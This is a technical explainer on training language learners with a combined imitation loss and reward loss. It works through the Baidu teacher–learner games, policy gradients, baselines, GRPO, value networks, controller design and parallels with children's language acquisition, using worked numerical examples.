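# Learning from a teacher's words and a teacher's reward in one training objective

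## What does the teacher give the learner?

Joint imitation and reinforcement learning is a way to train a neural network, the learner, to use language by letting it talk with a teacher. After each of the learner's replies, the teacher answers in words and gives a number that expresses approval or disapproval. The learner is trained both to predict the teacher's words and to adjust its own replies to get higher numbers. The teacher can be a person, another model or, as in most of the early experiments, a short program that follows a script.

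*Listen, Interact and Talk* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2017), from Baidu, describes one of the simplest versions. The learner sees an image with four objects around it, one in each compass direction, and a scripted teacher asks "what is on the south". If an apple is there and the learner answers "banana is on the south", the teacher replies "no apple is on the south" and gives a reward of −1. If the learner answers "apple is on the south", the teacher replies "yes apple is on the south" and gives a reward of +1. The script includes the "yes" or "no" only half of the time.

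The teacher's sentence contains the right answer, with the vocabulary and word order it needs, but doesn't reliably show whether the learner's own reply was right. Without the prefix, the sentence is the same either way, and the learner could tell only by comparing it with its reply. The reward does show whether the reply was acceptable, but with two possible values it carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show what a better reply would have been. The script accepts only an exact match with one of the expected forms, so "apple on south" gets the same −1 as "banana is on the south" or a string of nonsense.

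*Interactive Language Acquisition with One-shot Visual Concept Learning through a Conversational Game* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, separates the teacher's words from its reward more clearly. In its game, the teacher can ask about objects that the learner has never seen. If the learner responds with a question, such as "what is it", the teacher names the object and gives +0.1. If the learner stays silent, the teacher still names the object but gives −1. The learner gets the same fact either way, so only the reward favours asking. A correct answer earns +1.

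Teachers differ in how much information their words give. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016), from Facebook AI Research, introduces ten variants of a question-answering task based on short stories about people who move between rooms. When the learner wrongly answers "bedroom" to "Where is Mary?", the teacher may reply with only "No, that's incorrect", with a correction ("No, the answer is kitchen") or with a hint ("No, they are downstairs"). In another variant the teacher gives a reason, such as "No, because John moved to the bathroom". The reward is a plus sign that stands for something like a nod, and a wrong answer gets none. Weston observed that a correction is as informative as an expert's answer if the learner can use it. The reward still matters because an untrained network has no way to tell that "yes" is a better reply to receive than "no".

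### Probabilities, rewards and gradients

The networks in this field do not look up sentences. Given the context $c$ (the conversation so far and, in the Baidu experiments, an image), the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},c)$$

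Cross-entropy measures how badly such a network predicted the actual words. It is $-\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},c)$, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the network gave to those words. If the teacher says "apple" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.5, the word adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it adds nothing. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. When the words are the teacher's, this cross-entropy is called the imitation loss.

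The same kind of network can also produce an utterance by sampling one word after another from its own probabilities. The learner's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the distribution from which it samples an utterance $a$ in a situation $s$. After the utterance, the learner receives only a reward $R(a)$, with no target sentence for comparison. It has no formula for the teacher's judgement, so it cannot differentiate the reward.

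Policy gradient methods get round this. The expected reward is $J=\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,R(a)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over utterances that the learner produces, so the learner can estimate it by speaking, collecting the rewards and multiplying. A positive reward makes an utterance more probable, and a negative reward makes it less probable. The reward loss is $-J$, so minimising it maximises the reward.

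Such estimates are noisy because each rests on a handful of random utterances. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the expected reward in that situation, from each reward and use the difference $R-b$, called the advantage, instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided that $b$ does not depend on the utterance, and can reduce the noise considerably. If a learner answers 90 per cent of the south questions correctly, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake, its expected reward is 0.8. Another correct answer then has an advantage of only 0.2, while a mistake has one of −1.8, so the mistake gets nine times as much weight in the update. A learner whose every utterance earns −1 has a baseline of −1 and an advantage of zero, so it learns nothing from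 the reward. In both Baidu papers, a separate part of the model, the value network, estimates the baseline.

Rewards may also come late. In the 2018 game a session can last six steps, and a question about an unknown object earns little at once but makes a correct answer possible later. To credit the question for that, the learner adds up the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t+\gamma\, r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

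The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each turn it is delayed. Both Baidu papers set it to 0.99, so a reward of +1 five turns away still counts as 0.95. At $\gamma=0.5$ it would count as 0.03, and the learner would have little reason to ask. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language model training today mostly sets $\gamma$ to 1 because it optimises the complete answer rather than each word.

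For large language models a value network is expensive, since it is typically about as big as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to do without one, called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every word of attempt $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. With four attempts, one correct (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0), the correct one gets about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, so a single correct attempt gets about +7.9. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no reward signal. GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can raise a word's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference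 copy.

### Three procedures that go by the name of imitation

The cross-entropy gradient and the policy gradient look alike. Lowering the cross-entropy on a sentence means following $\nabla \log p$ of that sentence, and the policy gradient follows $\nabla \log \pi$ of an utterance, multiplied by its reward or advantage. They differ in who produced the words and how the words are weighted. These differences are also the easiest way to distinguish three procedures that papers on this subject all describe as some kind of imitation.

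A learner can imitate an expert student. The expert answers the teacher's questions, and the learner trains on those answers. For the question "Where is Mary?", for example, the target is "kitchen". Weston compares this to a child listening to its parents talk to each other. It is ordinary supervised learning, and the target is exactly what the learner should say when the teacher questions it. But somebody has to supply the expert, and the learner takes no part in the conversation.

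A learner can instead predict the teacher's own words. If it answers "bedroom", its target is the teacher's reply, "No, the answer is kitchen". This requires no expert student, since the teacher replies anyway during the conversation. Zhang and colleagues call this approach third-person imitation. Its drawback is that the teacher and learner have different roles, so words such as "yes", "no", "you" and "I" do not carry over unchanged from one to the other. Weston's forward prediction (FP) also has the teacher's reply as its target, but uses it to teach the learner which answer is right rather than how to talk like a teacher.

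Finally, a learner can keep only its own rewarded answers and train on them with cross-entropy. Weston calls this reward-based imitation (RBI), an unfortunate name because the method uses the teacher's reward but not the teacher's words. Weston derives it as a degenerate case of policy gradient, in which the answers come from a fixed policy rather than from the learner as it improves. This leaves little to train on when the fixed policy is rarely right. In one of Weston's settings, it answers correctly 1 per cent of the time, which leaves about ten usable answers from 1,000 training questions.

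*DeepSeekMath* draws the same connection for language models. Supervised training gives every example a weight of 1. Training on the model's own correct answers gives those answers a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. GRPO gives graded weights, which are negative for attempts that score below the group's average. In the paper's experiments, training on correct answers from the current model clearly beat training on correct answers from the initial model, although the two performed about equally early on, when the current model had not yet changed much.

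In Baidu's version of a joint objective that combines imitation with reward, the learner imitates the teacher by predicting the teacher's words. There is no expert student to imitate, and the learner's own rewarded answers fall under the reward term.

### The comparison with children

The Baidu researchers took their motivation from infants. Both of their papers cite *Verbal Behavior* (1957), in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated speech as behaviour shaped by its consequences. In his account, people respond to what a child says, and this changes what the child says next. Skinner called mere repetition "echoic behavior", and Zhang and colleagues use the term for what a network acquires when it only imitates.

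The 2017 and 2018 papers add two comparisons. A trained parrot mimics well but cannot hold a conversation, which is supposed to show imitation without reinforcement. Babies who cannot hear do not fully develop speech, which is supposed to show reinforcement without imitation. Neither comparison fits very well. People commonly train parrots with food, so the parrot has also had reinforcement. The 2017 paper refers to the babies' "language capabilities", but the 2018 paper refers to their speaking, which is more accurate because deaf children who grow up among signers acquire a full language. The comparisons explain why someone would try both signals together, but they are not evidence that a network needs both.

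Researchers dispute whether children use corrective feedback to learn grammar. Parents rarely correct grammatical errors explicitly, but some researchers had argued that parents respond somewhat differently to well-formed and ill-formed sentences. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, replied that such feedback is too weak to be necessary. A child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical, and no form of the feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. Marcus concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their mistakes. His argument does not apply to the Baidu learner, whose teacher judges every answer correctly, so a single −1 shows that a reply was wrong. But it weakens the analogy between the learner and a child, because the scripted teacher's feedback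 is far more informative than that of the parents Marcus describes.

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them for the kind of utterance that does not prompt a caregiver to ask for clarification. The models then produced more grammatical utterances but did no better on benchmarks of grammatical knowledge. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) compared several kinds of feedback in the same way. The most useful was the caregiver's reuse of the child's sentence structure, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too". A reward based on this reuse raised the estimated probability that an utterance was grammatical by 6 to 8 percentage points. Rewards based on the caregiver's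 warmth, or on whether the caregiver stayed on the child's topic, lowered that probability. No reward reliably improved the benchmark scores.

In both studies, the caregivers' replies reached the learner only as a score. A separate reward model, trained on real conversations, predicted the kind of response an utterance tends to get and reduced it to one number. During the reward stage, the learner was not trained to predict what the caregiver would say, so these experiments test learning from the teacher's reward but not from the teacher's words.

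## How are the two signals combined in one loss?

The Baidu learner minimises the plain sum of an imitation loss and a reward loss. In their 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues write this joint objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[-\sum_t \log p^{\mathrm I}_\theta(w^{t+1}\mid w^{1:t},v)\Big]}_{\text{imitation loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^{\mathrm R}_\theta}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^{t}\, r^{t+1}\Big]}_{\text{reward loss}}$$

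Here $t$ counts the turns of a conversation, $v$ is the image, $w^t$ is the teacher's sentence at turn $t$, and $w^{1:t}$ is all the teacher's sentences so far. After the learner replies, the teacher gives the next sentence $w^{t+1}$ and the reward $r^{t+1}$. The network's parameters $\theta$ define two distributions over sentences, the prediction $p^{\mathrm I}$ of what the teacher will say and the learner's policy $p^{\mathrm R}$. The first expectation is over the teacher's sentences $S$, and the second is over conversations in which the learner follows its policy.

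The 2018 objective is nearly the same. It uses $p^{\mathrm S}$ for the policy and does not discount the first reward. The only substantive difference is that the prediction now depends on the learner's replies as well as the teacher's sentences. The 2017 network had to predict the teacher's feedback without access to the reply that prompted it, so it had little basis for predicting whether the feedback would begin with "yes" or "no".

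Neither paper puts a coefficient on either term, but that doesn't give the two equal weight. The 2018 game has a vocabulary of 80 words. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over them has a cross-entropy of about 4.4 per word, or 22 for a five-word sentence, while the reward for a turn is at most 1 in absolute value. The scale of the rewards also acts as a coefficient, since doubling every reward would double the reward gradient.

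Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make the weight explicit. They train a language model on critiques that a larger model writes about its attempts. Written as a loss, their objective is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h r_h\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h -\log p(c_h\mid x_h,y_h)\Big],$$

where $x_h$ is the prompt at turn $h$, $y_h$ the model's attempt, $r_h$ its reward and $c_h$ the critique. With $\lambda=1$, this has the form of the Baidu sum without a discount.

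In both objectives, the teacher's sentences depend on what the learner said before, so changing $\theta$ changes which sentences the learner has to predict as well as how well it predicts them. A full derivative of the imitation loss would therefore contain its own policy gradient, which would lower the loss by making the learner less likely to say anything that draws an unpredictable response. Zhang and colleagues leave this part out of their gradient and treat the teacher's sentences as fixed data. Song and colleagues do the same, explaining that predicting critiques remains ordinary supervised learning when the attempts are held constant.

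### One step of training

Suppose the teacher in the 2018 game shows the learner an unfamiliar object, a cherry, and asks "what is this". The learner samples the reply "what is it" from its policy. The teacher answers "it is cherry" and gives a reward of +0.1. The program stores the conversation so far, the image, the reply, the teacher's answer and the reward, and later draws batches of 16 from this store, a technique called experience replay.

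For the exchange about the cherry, the program computes two gradients. One comes from the cross-entropy on the teacher's sentence, "it is cherry". The other is a policy gradient on the learner's own sentence, "what is it", weighted by the advantage of having said it. The program adds the two gradients and moves the parameters a small step (both papers use the Adagrad optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001). What the network learns from the teacher's sentence can affect its own speech only through the parameters that the two distributions share.

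The policy gradient assumes that replies come from the current policy, but replayed replies come from an older one. This may not matter much. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) collected batches of answers from a question-answering network before updating it, so their training also used a slightly outdated policy. They found the results very robust to batch size and did not correct for the mismatch.

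### Three possible replies, or a thousand

A toy example shows how differently the two terms act. A learner chooses among $N$ replies, all equally likely at first. The right reply earns +1 and every other reply earns −1. Whatever the learner picks, the teacher then says the right reply. The learner uses the same distribution to predict the teacher's reply and to choose its own, so as it comes to expect a reply from the teacher, it also becomes more likely to say that reply.

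The network gives each reply a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $p$ be the probability of the right reply and $z$ its score. Imitation raises $\log p$, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$. With a reward of 1 for the right reply and $-1$ for any other, the expected reward is $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $2p(1-p)$.

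| Probability of the right reply | Imitation gradient, $1-p$ | Expected reward gradient, $2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9/10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The reward gradient is always $2p$ times the imitation gradient, where $p$ is the learner's probability of choosing the right reply. When the learner chooses at random, the two gradients are of similar size with three possible replies, but the imitation gradient is 500 times as large with a thousand. The reward gradient becomes the larger of the two once the learner is right more than half the time, so the balance between the terms shifts during training even though no coefficient changes.

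*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this relation for pass-or-fail tasks. The gradient of the log-probability of success equals the gradient of the probability of success, $p$, divided by $p$. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give exactly this ratio between the log-probability gradient and the reward gradient, and rewards of +1 and −1 double the reward gradient.

These are averages, and the learner has to estimate the reward gradient from its own replies. At $N=1{,}000$ the learner's expected reward is −0.998. A wrong reply then has an advantage of −0.002 and the right one an advantage of 1.998, so nearly everything the learner can find out from the reward comes from the right reply, which has a probability of one in a thousand. After 1,000 attempts there is still a 37 per cent chance that the learner has never given it. Song and colleagues derive the same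 scaling for language models under simplified assumptions. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, a reliable estimate of even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. The learner can estimate the imitation gradient without ever succeeding, because the teacher supplies the right reply after the first mistake.

A thousand replies is not many for a network that composes sentences word by word. If it picked three words at random from a vocabulary of 80, it would produce a particular sentence, such as "this is cherry", on average once in 512,000 tries.

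More samples would reduce the noise, but the expected gradient would still be tiny. According to *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), this holds whenever the rewards for a given input hardly vary under the model's own policy, whatever their average. In the toy example, the expected reward gradient is half the variance of the reward. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and inputs whose rewards hardly vary still contribute almost nothing to it.

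The reward gradient can also pull a learner towards the wrong reply. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three choices. When the policy starts with a probability of 0.05 on the best choice and 0.01 on an inferior one, training gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the inferior choice and takes more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. The imitation gradient in the toy example doesn't have this problem, because it always raises the score of the teacher's reply.

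*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* weights the reward differently so that learning from it comes close to imitation. A standard policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by the number of all attempts. Dividing by the number of successes instead restores the factor of $1/p$, more accurately as the number of attempts grows. But this method needs at least one success to average over. With 64 attempts per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, 94 per cent of groups contain none.

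### When the teacher's words are the wrong reply

The toy teacher always says what the learner should have said, which makes imitation look better than it is. The Baidu teacher also asks questions, so a network that predicts the teacher well must give those questions a high probability.

Suppose a learner that knows what a cherry is hears "what is this". It gets +1 for answering "this is cherry" and −1 for repeating the question. The teacher's next sentence is another question half of the time and "this is cherry" the other half. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner, which again uses a single distribution for prediction and policy, responds with the question. The imitation gradient on the question's score is $0.5-q$, so imitation alone moves $q$ toward 0.5. The reward gradient is $-2q(1-q)$, which lowers the score whenever $0<q<1$. The two gradients sum to zero at $q\approx0.19$.

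So the learner would keep answering about one question in five with a question, however long it trained. Its average reward would be 0.62 rather than 1, and it would predict the teacher less well than a pure imitator would. A larger coefficient on the reward would make the echoes rarer but never remove them.

The "yes" or "no" in half of the 2017 teacher's feedback creates a conflict with exactly these numbers, because "yes apple is on the south" is a good prediction of the teacher but a wrong reply under exact-match scoring. In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 dialogues, a network trained on imitation alone answers the teacher's questions with "what is this". Their joint learner can avoid the compromise because a small controller network lets its policy differ from its prediction.

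### Rewards that arrive later

So far every reply has had its own reward at once. A session of the 2018 game, however, can last six steps and involves two kinds of object. The teacher picks one of them and, at random, asks about it, says nothing or names it. The rewards depend on that move:

| Teacher's move | Learner's reply | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks or says nothing | asks a question | +0.1 | the teacher names the object |
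| asks or says nothing | stays silent | −1 | the teacher names the object |
| asks or says nothing | names the object correctly | +1 | the session ends |
| asks or says nothing | anything else | −1 | the teacher moves on |
| names the object | repeats the name correctly | 0 | the session continues |
| names the object | anything else | −1 | the session continues |

The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on reward alone never spoke in the word-level test. A silent learner receives −1 six times, so the network's average score was −6.0.

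In one session about an unfamiliar object, the learner asks what it is, repeats the name and then answers the teacher's question correctly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the return from the first step is $0.1+0.99\cdot0+0.99^2\cdot1\approx1.08$. In another session, the learner stays silent at first but then repeats and answers just as well, for a return of $-1+0+0.98\approx-0.02$. The later reward counts equally in both, so the difference of 1.1 comes entirely from the first step, and asking would have the higher return with any discount factor.

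The discount does matter when the learner already knows the object. Answering at once returns 1. Asking first, repeating the name and then answering returns 1.08 if the teacher gives the learner another chance to answer, because the published rules give a reward of 0.1 for a question whether or not the object is new. The immediate answer would always be the better choice only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.95. Stalling is less attractive because the teacher chooses its next move at random and there is a limit of six steps. The trained learner can't have stalled often, since it succeeded in 97 per cent of the word-level tests, and Zhang and colleagues count a session as a failure if the learner doesn't answer a question about an object it has been taught.

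To credit a question with a reward that comes two turns later, the learner needs an estimate of what its present situation is worth. The value network $V$ provides this. Its inputs are a summary of the conversation and a confidence score, which is high when the learner's memory holds a name for the object in the image. It can therefore give a familiar cherry a higher value than an unfamiliar one. Training minimises the squared difference between two successive estimates:

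$$\mathcal{L}^{V}=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(s_t)-r^{t+1}-\gamma V'(s_{t+1})\big)^2\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$, and $V'$ is an older copy of the value network. (Both papers print $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$ in this formula, evidently for the same purpose.)

Suppose the learner always asks, repeats and answers, and all values start at zero. The situation just before the answer soon gets a value of 1, because the reward follows immediately. Repeating earns no reward, but once the copy $V'$ contains the new value, the situation before the repetition has a target of $0.99\cdot1=0.99$. Asking earns 0.1, so after the next copy, the situation before the question has a target of $0.1+0.99\cdot0.99\approx1.08$. Each copy lets the reward for the answer affect the target one turn earlier.

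The copy is there to keep training stable. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the problem as a "runaway target", because if the same network computes both sides of the comparison, an update that moves $V(s_t)$ towards its target also moves the target. The Baidu programs keep $V'$ fixed and periodically overwrite it with the current parameters. A common alternative blends a little of the new network into the copy at every update. Using a copy was established practice well before there was a full theory of it. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) later proved that under mild conditions and with a well-chosen interval between copies, the estimates converge even in settings where the simpler method without a copy often fails to converge.

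The advantage of a reply then compares what happened with what the value network expected:

$$A_t=r^{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If the learner asks about unfamiliar objects half of the time and stays silent the other half, the value of the first step is the average of 1.08 and −0.02, or 0.53. A question then has an advantage of about $1.08-0.53=0.55$, and silence one of −0.55. The learner gets this information after a single turn, without waiting for the session to end. (The 2018 paper defines the advantage with the opposite sign because it works with the gradient of a loss.)

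This holds only if the values are right. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that the one-step formula gives a biased policy gradient when $V$ is inaccurate. Summing all the rewards that followed avoids that bias but adds noise from every later turn. Their method blends the two approaches. The Baidu papers use the one-step version, which relies most heavily on the value network.

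Schulman and colleagues also treat the discount factor as a way to reduce noise, though it makes the learner ignore effects that come much later than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma=0.99$ that is 100 steps, so in a six-step game the discount removes almost nothing, and the learner could have done nearly as well without it.

### One turn, or one score for many words

Most of this is unnecessary when the conversation consists of one question and one answer. In the task of Li and colleagues, the episode ends after the teacher asks a question, the learner picks an answer and the teacher reacts. There is no later reward to discount and no next situation to evaluate, so the advantage reduces to $r-b$, where a simple linear model estimates the baseline $b$ from the network's final output. Li and colleagues compare this set-up to a contextual bandit, the standard name for a problem in which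 a choice doesn't affect the situations that follow.

GRPO training on single answers also uses no discount, although an answer may run to hundreds of words that all get the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that a filler word therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step in the reasoning. A discount of 0.99 per word would multiply the reward by about 0.007 for a word 500 places before the end, but it would not help identify the decisive step. The Baidu learner also gives equal credit to all the words within a reply, but its replies have at most six words, and its value network evaluates each turn separately.

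GRPO would lose that separation between turns if it were applied to a whole session of the 2018 game. Suppose a group contains two sessions, one in which the learner asks first and one in which it starts with silence. Their undiscounted rewards total 1.1 and 0, for an average of 0.55. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, every reply in the first session gets an advantage of +0.55 and every reply in the second gets −0.55. The second session ends with a correct answer, and this update makes that answer less likely because of a silence two turns earlier. With a value network, the answer's advantage would be 1 minus the value expected at that point, whatever had happened before.

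Mishra and colleagues call this a bias that grows with each turn and conclude that GRPO is inherently a method for single turns, which seems too strong. The advantage they calculate for a given turn is indeed inaccurate, but Schulman and colleagues list the total reward of a session among the valid weights for a policy gradient. Rewards from earlier turns don't depend on what the learner says now, so their effect on the gradient averages out to zero. In the example, correct answers follow a question as often as they follow silence, and over many sessions the +0.55 and −0.55 cancel. Without a value network, GRPO mainly loses precision, and it needs more conversations to make up for that.

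## How can a network that predicts the teacher's words produce its own?

Both Baidu designs use the same weights to predict the teacher's sentences and to generate the network's own, which is called parameter sharing. Adding an imitation loss to a reward loss achieves little if each one trains a separate network, because the network that predicts the teacher's next sentence could become very good at it while the one that generates sentences did not improve.

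Listening and speaking share one recurrent network. It takes in one word at a time and keeps a summary of the conversation in a list of numbers, its state, which has 1,024 entries in the 2018 version. After each word, it updates the state and uses it to predict the next word. Its next input is the word the teacher actually said when it is listening, and the word it has just produced when it is speaking. Zhang and colleagues draw listening and speaking as separate boxes (an encoding and an action network in 2017, an interpreter and a speaker in 2018), but both use the same weights. A network that has learned to predict an object's name after the teacher's "this is" can therefore say such a sentence itself, even if it has never received a reward for one, as long as it has a state to start from.

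### The controller

The obvious choice is the state $h$ that the network has reached after reading the teacher's latest sentence. But a learner that starts there, with the same weights, says whatever it expects the teacher to say next. Zhang and colleagues therefore insert a controller, which shifts the state before the learner speaks:

$$c=h+f(h)$$

The policy is then the prediction of the teacher's words from a different starting state:

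$$p^{\mathrm S}(a\mid h,v)=p^{\mathrm I}(a\mid h+f(h),v)$$

In the 2018 design, $f$ has three fully connected layers with 1,024 outputs each. These layers have about 3 million weights, a third as many as the recurrent network and its input layers. The function $f$ also takes the memory's confidence score as an input, so the shift can depend on whether the learner has a name for the object.

The $h$ on the right-hand side is a skip connection. When $f(h)$ is zero, the state passes through unchanged and the learner keeps all the speech it learned by imitation. If $c$ were just $f(h)$, an untrained controller would start the speaker in a state unlike any it had reached while listening, and the result would probably be gibberish. The controller would then have to learn from reward how to reproduce useful states, which would be difficult because gibberish receives hardly any reward.

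The 2018 game shows how much this helps. Words picked at random almost never form the right sentence, but the teacher's grammar allows only 24 utterances about a given object: 15 questions, eight forms of statement, and silence. A learner that had mastered this grammar and knew the object would name it a third of the time by picking one of the 24 at random, which is often enough for the reward to be useful.

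The two papers also restrict which loss can change which weights. In the 2017 paper, a gradient-stopping layer sits between the controller and its input. It passes $h$ forward unchanged but blocks the reward gradient, so the reward can't alter how the network reads. Zhang and colleagues say its purpose is "to encapsulate all the modulation ability within the controller". The layer also protects the prediction of the teacher's words from the noisy reward gradient, since that prediction depends on the same $h$.

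Their published formula for the 2017 policy gradient covers the choice of starting state but not the words that follow, so the reward doesn't train the speaking weights either. Imitation trains the recurrent network, and the reward trains the controller. Although the joint objective is written as a sum, in practice it is closer to two training problems, linked because the controller has to work with whatever language the recurrent network has learned so far.

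In the 2018 model, both losses train the shared weights. The policy gradient reaches these weights through the probabilities of the learner's words, and Zhang and colleagues no longer mention a gradient stop. They keep the imitation signal out of the controller by sending it through the skip connection. The controller is meant to make the learner's speech differ from the teacher's, whereas an imitation loss would train it to make the teacher's next sentence easier to predict.

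### Hearing only the other part

The Baidu papers take the term third-person imitation from research on control tasks. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) describes agents that learn simple tasks, such as one with an inverted pendulum, from a teacher whom they see from a different viewpoint. Nobody tells the agent which of the teacher's states corresponds to which of its own, but teacher and agent at least pursue the same goal. In a conversation they don't, which makes the borrowed term sound milder than the problem is. In the 2018 game, the learner often has to do nearly the opposite of what the teacher does:

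| What the learner has just heard | What the teacher may say next | What the learner should say |
|---|---|---|
| a question or silence about an unfamiliar object | the object's name | a question |
| a question or silence about a familiar object | the object's name, if the learner gives no answer | the object's name |
| a statement that names the object | a question, nothing or another statement | the object's name |

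In the dialogues that Zhang and colleagues published, a learner trained only by imitation, without the reward, replies to "this is apple" with "what is this". Asked "what is there" about a fruit it has never seen, it answers "i can observe condor", naming a bird from its training set. Both replies are reasonable guesses at the teacher's next sentence, because the teacher often asks a question after a statement and often names an object after asking about it.

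The condor answer points to something imitation can't teach. The scripted teacher knows every name, so it asks questions only to test the learner, and its speech contains no example of someone who doesn't know the answer. The joint learner has to turn the test questions into requests for information. In one session, the teacher says "tell what you can observe" and the joint learner replies "tell what you observe". The teacher answers "i observe cherry", and the learner repeats "cherry". The learner takes every phrase from the teacher and learns from the reward when to use it.

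The "yes" and "no" of the 2017 game work similarly. The network learns to produce the teacher's feedback with and without the prefix, and the controller only has to steer it towards the version without the prefix. But if the teacher never says a useful reply such as "I don't know", the controller has no ready-made sentence to steer towards. The 2018 learner could in principle discover such a reply by trial and error, but finding a sentence by chance is difficult.

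### "I" and "you"

Zhang and colleagues also list "you" and "I" among the words that a learner may have to adapt. In their 2018 game, the teacher says "what do you see" and "i see apple". The learner can use both sentences unchanged because both are looking at the same object, so the network never has to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

Hearing only speech addressed to oneself can be a serious handicap in learning pronouns. In *Learning of First, Second, and Third Person Pronouns*, Oshima-Takane, Takane and Takane (1998) trained small networks to produce the right pronoun given who was speaking, who was being addressed and whom the pronoun referred to. Twenty networks learned only from speech addressed to a simulated child, 20 from speech between other people, and 20 from a mixture. The first group learned that "you" means the child and "me" means anyone else. This rule is wrong, but it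 fitted all their training data, and they learned it in an average of 97 passes through the data, against 267 for the networks trained only on speech between other people.

The researchers later added "he" and "she", and finally sentences in which the child was the speaker. Networks trained only on speech addressed to the child needed another 458 passes to learn these sentences. Those trained only on overheard speech needed 31, and those trained on a mixture of both needed 11. A few networks in the last two groups needed no further training.

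Some children make the same mistake. In *The learning of first and second pronouns in English*, Oshima-Takane, Takane and Shultz (1999) note that most English-speaking children master these pronouns by age three, but some persistently call themselves "you" and other people "me". The networks in their study made fewer errors when they were exposed to more overheard speech and more speakers.

The Baidu learner has one teacher and never overhears anyone, so it is in the worst of these positions. A reward might correct a reversed pronoun, but the 1998 simulation doesn't test that. Its last phase supplied the right pronoun for each of the child's sentences, whereas a reward would only have shown whether the learner's choice was right.

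### Random states or random words

A policy gradient requires varied replies to compare, and the 2017 model gets them by varying the starting state. The program draws a vector $k$ from a bell curve centred on the controller's output $c$, and another layer sets the width of the curve. The network then produces the sentence without further randomness, using beam search, which keeps the most probable beginnings at each word and selects the most probable sentence at the end. If the reply earns more reward than expected, the gradient moves $c$ towards the $k$ that led to it.

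This keeps the noise from disturbing individual words, but many starting states lead to the same sentence, so much of the variation doesn't change what the teacher hears. Suppose the state were a single number $k$, and the network made a statement whenever $k$ was below 1 and asked a question whenever it was above 1. With $c=0$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner would ask a question about 2 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would practically never ask one and could not discover that questions are rewarded.

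The 2018 learner starts from $c$ itself and samples each word from the network's probabilities, except in tests, where it takes the most probable word. If "what" has a 2 per cent chance of opening a reply, the learner will try it about once in 50 replies, and a good reward raises the probability of the words it said. Imitation also helps, because a network trained to predict the teacher's questions assigns their opening words a reasonable probability.

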